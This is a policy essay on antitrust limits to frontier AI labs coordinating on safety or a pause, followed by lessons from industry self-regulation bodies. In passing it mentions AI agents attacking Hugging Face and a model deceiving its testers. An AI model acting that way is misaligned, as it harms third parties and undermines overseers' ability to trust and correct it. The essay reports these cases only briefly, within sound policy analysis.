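Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) prohibits rival companies from agreeing to compete less, and labs that promise each other to slow down are doing roughly that. A lab accused of breaking a safety agreement might therefore argue that the agreement was illegal. Courts often refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the lab might recover its deposit and carry on racing.

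### How American and European law treat agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts treat only a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output.

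Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies then have to show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

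A joint pause in AI development looks like a restriction of output. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts sometimes weigh the effects of even an output restriction, either because they have little experience with the arrangement or because the product could not exist without cooperation. Sports leagues are the usual example of the second reason, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. No court has ruled on a pause in AI training, so a judge might consider the labs' reasons for one, but the labs could not count on it.

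The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Department can also bring criminal ones. A convicted company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and a convicted executive can face up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general and customers can sue too, so a sympathetic president could not protect the labs alone. Customers who win recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $600 million and could recover $1.8 billion, and each lab could be liable for the whole amount.

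In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. The ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. It would be hard for a pact that included all the leading labs to meet the last condition.

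| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Article 101 |
| Strictest category | Illegal per se | Restriction "by object", with no need to prove harm |
| Possible defence | Benefits to competition, if the rule of reason applies | The four conditions |
| Penalties | Criminal fines, prison and triple damages | Fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, and damages |
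| Effect on the contract | A court may refuse to enforce it | The prohibited terms are automatically void |

For Google's parent company, 10 percent of 2024 revenue would be about $35 billion, more than three times the largest fine it could face under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Three cases about safety and technology

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, calling this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already chosen competition, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The Court therefore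 did not need to decide whether the engineers were right about safety.

Labs that agreed to slow down would be making almost the same argument. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient with them because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing from the labs. But this seems to be a difference of scale, since a falling bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The labs would have a better chance if they could point to a benefit for competition. For example, a common safety test lets customers compare models in a way that each lab's own tests don't.

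In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on this equipment without charge, but the government said they had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date and not to advertise having them first. In 1964, it alleged, they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by other companies, and the carmakers found that they could equip their 1966 models.

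The carmakers settled that autumn without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about those controls. Labs that promised to introduce a new safeguard only when all of them were ready would be making a similar agreement. No lab could gain a commercial advantage by introducing the safeguard first, so each would have less reason to develop it quickly.

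In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler. All three could clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, so each knew the others would not try to clean exhaust much better. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing.

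The Commission told the carmakers that they had been free to standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. Similarly, labs can probably agree on how to run a test or on the format of an incident report, but a common minimum for safeguards should leave every lab free to do more.

The two car cases are imperfect precedents for a limit on the pace of AI development, because the carmakers allegedly held back technology that protected the public, while the labs would be holding back technology that might endanger it. The labs' position is closer to that of the engineers, who lost their case.

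### Which terms carry the most risk

Felstead thinks courts would probably allow most joint safety work, including sharing incident reports and testing each other's models. The ratings below are rough because no court has ruled on such terms between AI labs.

| Term | Legal risk | Main concern | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerabilities and incidents | Low | A report may reveal a rival's release plans | A neutral body removes those details |
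| Common tests | Low to moderate | Large labs may design tests that shut out small ones | An open process and published methods |
| Common minimum safeguards | Moderate | The minimum may become a ceiling | Each lab is free to do more |
| A pause ordered by a shared auditor | High | One lab's failed test stops another lab's work | The auditor reports and each lab decides |
| Joint release dates | Very high | Rivals decide together when customers get products | Each lab sets its own date after testing |
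| Agreed limits on compute or pace | Very high | The labs restrict output and technical development | A legal requirement |

Even shared safety tests can lead to antitrust suits. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The proposal to approve them narrowly failed, and a plastic-pipe maker sued. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel companies from liability. A lab might face a similar suit if only its own kind of model could pass its test.

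The legal risk of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing depends on which of its four versions the labs choose. A lab that pauses alone, under public pressure, has made no agreement. A law that requires labs to pause doesn't create a conspiracy. If the labs sign a contract with each other to pause together, Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the contract as illegal per se. An arrangement in which each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion.

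Separate contracts may not be enough to avoid liability, however. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had helped five book publishers conspire over e-book prices, although each had signed its own contract with Apple. Each publisher knew that the others were signing similar terms and relied on them to do so. Labs that accepted a pause only because their rivals had accepted it would be in a similar position.

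Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating that make a pause effective also prove that the labs have an agreement. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a pacing agreement. A deposit would be particularly good evidence for a plaintiff, because companies do not usually put up billions of dollars unless they have agreed to something.

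Informal steps also carry some risk. If one lab publicly says it will wait 14 days before using a new model in research, and a rival copies it, neither has necessarily agreed to anything. If the first lab says it will wait only if its rival does, and the rival accepts, a court could treat the exchange as an offer and acceptance. A plaintiff's lawyer might quote Kaplan's remark that Anthropic was "responding in kind" to OpenAI's perplexity figures, although publishing a measurement does not restrict anyone's output.

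Well-meaning labs can also make illegal agreements that have little to do with pace. Felstead gives the example of two labs that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that they can afford more safety research, which is price fixing. If they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, they would be dividing the market. Courts treat both as illegal per se.

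### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The labs already exchange some safety information under a written agreement. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body set up in 2023, announced it in March 2025. Amazon and Meta had joined the four founders by then and signed it too, but Musk's company was not a member. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a wording that gets a model past its safeguards;
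- threats, such as attempts to steal or misuse a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how it works. The Forum does not appear to have published how many reports its members file or whether the reports lead anyone to fix a flaw, so outsiders can't tell how much members use the exchange.

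The best-known use of the exchange concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing signs of distillation through the Forum. They suspected Chinese developers of doing it without permission. Uncertainty about antitrust law reportedly limited what the labs shared, even though all three had a strong commercial interest in cooperating.

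In this example, a lab that learns of a suspicious customer from the Forum can close the account on its own judgement. But if the three labs agreed not to serve that customer, they would be organising a boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se.

### Protections that already exist

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust exemption suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three federal laws are especially relevant.

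The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 protects joint research, testing and the exchange of research information. Courts must judge such work under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff who wins can recover only its actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Labs could design tests together under this law. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it would probably not cover a joint pause.

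The same law protects organisations that develop standards, which might help SAFA, the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. To qualify, an organisation needs a process that is open, balances the interests involved and allows appeals. A body run only by three large labs might fail this test. The protection covers only the organisation itself, so a plaintiff could still sue the labs that take part.

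The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and completely exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information to prevent or investigate cyber threats. A warning that AI agents were attacking a particular website would probably qualify, but a finding that a model deceives its testers might not. Congress has renewed the law only for short periods since its original term ended in September 2025, so labs should check that it is in force before relying on it.

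Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It may come closer than any other existing power to covering a limit on the pace of AI development. But its usual purpose is to increase production, so a president would have to argue that reducing or delaying production of advanced AI helps to defend the country.

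The labs can also lobby together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Unofficial encouragement from the government protects companies much less. In 1940 the Court held that oil companies had fixed prices illegally even if federal officials had known and approved, because Congress had not authorised the price-fixing. The White House told the three labs to agree among themselves, and Trump signed the Accord with six company leaders, but neither step exempts anyone from the Sherman Act.

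Federal agencies give less guidance than they used to on when competitors can work together. The Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", for example for research partners who faced at least three independent rival efforts. A safety agreement works better when few strong labs stay outside it, so the most useful agreement would have been the least likely to qualify for that zone. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work between AI labs.

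A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the Department says it doesn't intend to sue, says it will sue, or declines to state its intentions. In 2014 the Department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which businesses would share cyber threats. Such a letter states only the Department's present intentions and does not bind states or private plaintiffs. No frontier lab appeared to have asked for one by late 2025. Felstead suggests that labs may fear the Department would decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more exposed than before.

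### The exemption dispute of 2026

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the labs or at least make them possible. He wrote that the government did not need to take part, but that it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

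Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. His position and Amodei's are compatible if they had different work in mind. Labs can share incident reports and allow in evaluators under existing law, as Altman implied. Amodei's caution was better founded for a joint limit on pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that, apart from embedded evaluators, it would limit its pace only if the whole industry did. Anthropic did take some small steps alone a month later.

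The request met resistance in Congress and the administration. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

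Ferguson's record does not suggest that he opposes all cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that he voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. But in August he cited near-weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition between AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A coordinated slowdown would probably reduce the number of releases, which the FTC under Ferguson might see as evidence of harm.

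In October the administration called the labs' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shield themselves from competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the labs as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This is much broader than Amodei's waiver for conversations. Either the labs had increased their demands since September or the two sides were describing the same request differently.

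The objection that safety agreements protect leading labs from competition applies to some terms more than others. A limit on pace that bound only the three leading labs would help their competitors catch up, but one that also bound every lab close behind could preserve the leaders' advantage. Expensive safety standards would protect the leaders more effectively, because large labs can afford them more easily than small ones.

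Ferguson's suspicion is harder to assess, because a lab might ask for both an exemption and a law requiring labs to slow down whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or only wanted protection from lawsuits. Asking for both can look greedy because the law would make the exemption unnecessary, but the law could take years, and a lab that wanted to slow down sooner would need an exemption in the meantime. It would be more informative to see whether the labs accepted an exemption that expired after a year, let officials attend every meeting and excluded anything to do with prices.

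Critics outside the government also objected to the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", but they also offer a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts from across the political spectrum and published anonymous extracts from their answers on 17 November. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought Congress might write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the developers had already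 shown they lacked the right incentives.

One expert, however, thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope", and an opponent of exemptions conceded that fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation. Another warned that agencies should not weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all, partly because of the engineers' case. If that expert is right, guidance could protect labs that share information about incidents, but not labs that agree to limit their pace. The Chamber chose the experts and the extracts, so the balance of opinion may not be typical.

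Felstead proposes narrower protections than a general exemption. He supports a draft law, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, that would protect labs when they exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. To cover pauses, he would amend the 1993 research law to allow restrictions on output for specific safety reasons, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This amendment would answer many of the critics' objections, but he doubts that Congress will act soon.

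### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

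The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei, and that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between such powerful companies would make a catastrophe more likely.

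The plaintiffs first have to show that an agreement existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough and that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement. Four leaders endorsed the same idea within nine hours, and Altman referred to "private discussions", both of which suggest an agreement. But the posts contained no date, rate or duty, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. The labs can argue that they endorsed a policy without making any promises to each other.

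The plaintiffs also need to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. A subscriber would find it hard to prove that a better model would have arrived sooner without it, because METR's autumn assessment suggested that Anthropic was speeding up, and OpenAI had its own reasons for pausing some training in September.

The court had apparently not ruled on any of this by early December 2026. Users can lose such claims early. In September a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in a separate suit that ChatGPT users had brought against Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud computing, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the case against the four labs is not dismissed early, the plaintiffs could demand the leaders' private messages, and the labs would face years of expense even if they eventually won. The labs' lawyers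 will probably advise them to put less in writing to each other until the case ends.

### How to run the talks

If the labs run their talks carefully, they can share safety information and design common tests without waiting for an exemption. The procedure below would not make an agreed limit on pace lawful.

1. **Write down the purpose before the first meeting.** The document should name a specific danger, list the topics that the labs may discuss and explain why no lab can deal with the danger alone. This protects them against the charge that they invented the safety reason later. It also lets a court check whether each exchange was necessary. A good purpose will not save an agreement that is illegal per se.

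2. **Have an antitrust lawyer at every meeting.** The lawyer approves the agenda, keeps minutes and stops any discussion that strays from it. If the others continue, a participant should object, leave and make sure that the minutes record the departure. This protects against careless remarks and against false accounts of what people agreed. It fails if the chief executives settle the real questions in private messages.

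3. **Exclude prices, costs, customers, release dates and product plans.** The labs should send safety researchers instead of the people who set prices or schedule launches. This protects against an exchange that lets rivals predict each other's moves and compete less, even if nobody makes a promise. A flaw in an unreleased model is harder to discuss safely, because the report shows that the model exists. The lab should describe the flaw and the fix without saying how capable the model is or when customers will get it.

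4. **Let a neutral party pool the data.** Each lab sends its reports to an outside body, which removes names and commercial details before passing on the safety lesson. This protects against labs learning each other's secrets. For statistics, old federal guidance for hospitals, since withdrawn, is still a useful model. It called for data at least three months old from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the total. With only two labs, each could work out the other's exact figure from the average by subtracting its own. Urgent warnings can't wait three months, so the neutral party should send those at once, with as little commercial detail as possible.

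5. **Let each lab decide alone what to do.** After a warning, each lab chooses its own response, records its reasons and does not ask what the others plan. Nobody votes on a common response or penalises a lab that chooses differently. This protects against a court inferring an agreement from similar decisions. It also means that no lab can rely on the others to hold back, so the procedure suits warnings and tests, where a lab gains little by cheating.

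6. **Ask for agency review before starting.** The labs should request a business review letter from the Justice Department and notify it and the FTC under the 1993 research law. They can also ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new legal questions. A favourable letter makes a surprise federal case much less likely, and the notification protects against triple damages for the work that the law covers. During the pandemic the American agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days, so a quick reply is possible if they want to give one. The labs should submit the sharing of incidents first, because it most resembles the cyber-threat platform that the Department accepted in 2014. They should put any proposal about pace in a separate request, so that doubts about it don't delay the rest.

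## Lessons from industries that policed themselves

A lawyer and an agenda can keep one meeting lawful, but a lasting agreement needs a permanent body to collect reports, update the rules and deal with members that ignore them. Companies in other dangerous industries have set up such bodies. Safety improved greatly under those in nuclear power and aviation. Researchers could measure little benefit from the chemical industry's programme in its first years. DNA suppliers' screening scheme covers most of the market but is fairly easy to get round.

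### Nuclear power: grades behind closed doors

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The public and regulators turned against the whole industry, which hurt every company that owned a nuclear plant. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as obeying the government's. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because the worst-run plant could ruin all the utilities.

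INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and described how these inspections work. A team of about 20 spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing its findings. A third of the team are permanent staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and looks at how managers deal with problems. INPO then shares the useful lessons with all its members, without naming the plant.

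INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives, 26 of them in 2011, in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants that received a 1, and one former manager compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

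The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own together, charges less for plants with good grades. It requires its members to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had tried to prove it. At that time NEIL could look at the grades only in INPO's office. INPO now gives NEIL copies of the full reports, according to the chapter INPO wrote about itself in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

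According to that chapter, INPO can also take its concerns to a utility's board and, if the utility still does not respond, suspend its membership. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

INPO used its influence most famously at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

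Accounts differ on how much INPO contributed to the dismissals. The oil spill commission writes that INPO "helped bring about" them. Trout (2025), citing Rees, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that INPO orchestrated the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. On either account, more than two years of inspections and letters had not fixed the plant, and it closed only when the regulator used its legal power.

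Over INPO's first three decades, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving none for comparison, and the NRC was also regulating them throughout. Greenpeace points out that INPO failed to prevent a near miss in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and lacks public transparency. INPO is secretive because it believes plant staff speak frankly only if outsiders will not see what they say, so the public cannot verify much of its success.

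### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Jean Bélanger, who led Canada's chemical producers, later said that after any company's mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (quoted in *Voluntary Codes*). The Canadian industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and American manufacturers adopted it in 1989. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent ten years earlier.

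Every member of the American trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kinds of programme a company should have but not how much pollution it should cut. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature, but nobody outside the company had to check it.

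*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. It used the reports that American plants must file with the federal government on their toxic chemical releases, and covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

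The researchers first weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they were, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then calculated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally release, and subtracted this from what it actually released:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A company improved if this figure fell from one year to the next. The adjustment matters because members tended to be large, and large plants release more.

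Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. In the main models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test had little data because few companies joined or left after 1990. They therefore warn against concluding that membership made companies worse, though they found no sign that it made them better.

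The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by almost half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting faster, while members continued at their old rate. Perhaps campaigners and regulators had shifted their attention to companies outside the programme. Members may also have reported their releases more accurately, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes two of the dangers of self-regulation: adverse selection, where poor performers join to benefit from the group's reputation, and moral hazard, where members stop trying once they have that benefit. Both are possible only while outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones. A safety body for AI labs would have the same problem if it gave every member a badge without inspecting any of them.

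When King and Lenox wrote, the association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The industry later tightened the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included checks by outsiders. From 2005 members also needed certification from an independent auditor.

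Economists who later studied the years from 1988 to 2001 again found no reduction in toxic air pollution at members' plants compared with similar plants outside the programme, and some of their estimates showed an increase. However, members seemed to have far fewer accidents. Companies may have worked harder to prevent explosions than routine emissions because explosions are more likely to make the news. These studies end before certification became compulsory, so they cannot show whether outside auditors improved the programme.

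### Aviation: sharing mistakes without punishing them

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

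Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually escapes an FAA penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

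Airlines later added their own reporting programmes, in which a panel of company, union and FAA representatives decides what to do about each report. Many also analyse data recorded on routine flights. Since 2007 they have pooled much of this information in a system that MITRE, a nonprofit, runs for the FAA. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see an individual competitor's data.

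Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s, when the government wanted to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80 percent in ten years. The team studies accidents and shared data, estimates which changes would save the most lives and asks its members to adopt them voluntarily. It reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. After a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, no American passenger airliner had an accident that killed more than one person for almost 16 years.

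Better aircraft and warning systems also helped, although getting airlines to install such equipment was part of the team's work. Fatal crashes are so rare that luck has a large effect on the figures.

The run ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport and 67 people died. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there 15,214 times in a little over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Despite this data, nobody had moved the helicopter route. A body that only collects incident reports can fail in the same way, so someone must be required to respond to a pattern by a fixed date.

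OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared the labs' talks to airlines' cooperation on safety. The comparison works for sharing incident reports but not for limiting the pace of development. Airlines rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, and they lose nothing when a competitor avoids a crash. But they have never agreed to fly less or to delay new aircraft. Boeing rushed the development of its 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American accident figures exclude both crashes because the planes belonged to foreign airlines.

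### DNA suppliers: most of the market, but not all

Biologists can order custom-made DNA by post. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address. The piece was harmless by itself, but the delivery showed that suppliers did not always check what they were selling or to whom.

In 2009 two large suppliers of synthetic DNA proposed a cheap, automatic check of orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Other companies and outside experts objected that such a list would miss too much. By the end of that year the two suppliers and three others had formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a stricter procedure. Members compare each order with known dangerous organisms, have an expert examine any match, check who the customer is and keep records for years. The competing proposals could easily have pushed companies toward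 the cheapest standard, but customers and critics could compare them in public.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. Someone who wants to build a virus needs only one willing supplier outside the consortium, or might make the DNA in their own laboratory with a benchtop machine. The same coverage would be much more reassuring in a scheme to cut pollution, because members with 80 percent of production could remove most of the harm.

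Screening can also fail within the scheme. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. The test was somewhat unfair to the suppliers, because the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation and might have passed any identity check. But it showed that a company can follow a screening procedure and still miss a buyer who has planned to evade it.

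Members pay for screening and lose the orders they refuse, while a competitor that does not screen can be faster and cheaper. In 2024 the US government tried to reduce this disadvantage by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. The requirement did not cover customers who spend their own money. In May 2025 a presidential order called for a new version of the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

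### Five conditions compared

The table compares the four schemes with the position of frontier labs in December 2026. The ratings are judgements.

| Scheme | Does one accident hurt everyone? | Regulator in the background | Outside inspection | What expulsion would cost | Do members compete on the thing restrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, badly | Can close a plant | Other utilities' staff, insurer and regulator | Probably its insurance | Very little |
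| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | Enforces pollution law, not the codes | None | Membership of a trade association | Somewhat, since cleaner production can cost more |
| Aviation safety programmes | Yes | Can ground an airline | The FAA | Access to shared data | Very little |
| Gene-synthesis consortium | Probably | Mostly guidance | Little | Some reputation | Yes, since a refused order is a lost sale |
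| Frontier labs | Partly | Can fine a lab, but issues no licences | By invitation | Nothing yet | Intensely, on pace |

Nuclear power and aviation have the best records, and in both industries a regulator can stop a company from operating. King and Lenox similarly note that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, less competition between them and what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", since insiders can be biased and competition law limits what a trade association may do to its members.

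Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Nuclear power has nearly all of them, so its success might depend on the regulator, the insurer, the lack of competition or some combination. The cases suggest that a common threat is not enough to make self-policing work. Bhopal frightened chemical companies as Three Mile Island frightened utilities, but the chemical companies responded with codes that no outsider checked.

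### Would an INPO for AI work?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are now "hostages of one another" and could learn from the nuclear industry. In Rees's sense, nuclear utilities were hostages because an accident at one would hurt the others, which gave each a reason to want the others to be careful. Bhardwaj also means that if one AI company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel forced to follow, which gives each a reason to be less careful itself.

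A terrible accident at one AI lab would probably bring strict laws for all of them. Smaller accidents can help a lab's rivals, because a customer who stops trusting ChatGPT can switch to Claude within minutes. By contrast, a household worried about its local nuclear plant usually could not choose another electricity company. Legal consequences can also fall on one lab, as when California sued only OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

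Competition alone evidently doesn't destroy a body like INPO, since some nuclear utilities now compete to sell electricity and, according to the NRC report, still share safety information. The usual objection to an INPO for AI, that nuclear utilities did not compete, is therefore slightly out of date. It was largely true in 1979, when most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices the government controlled.

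A more important difference is that safety usually saves a nuclear plant money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), INPO executive Jeff Place says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. INPO's annual budget of about $110 million comes to a little over $1 million for each American reactor, so INPO pays for itself if it prevents one such shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years. A utility that follows its advice therefore tends to earn more, whatever other utilities do.

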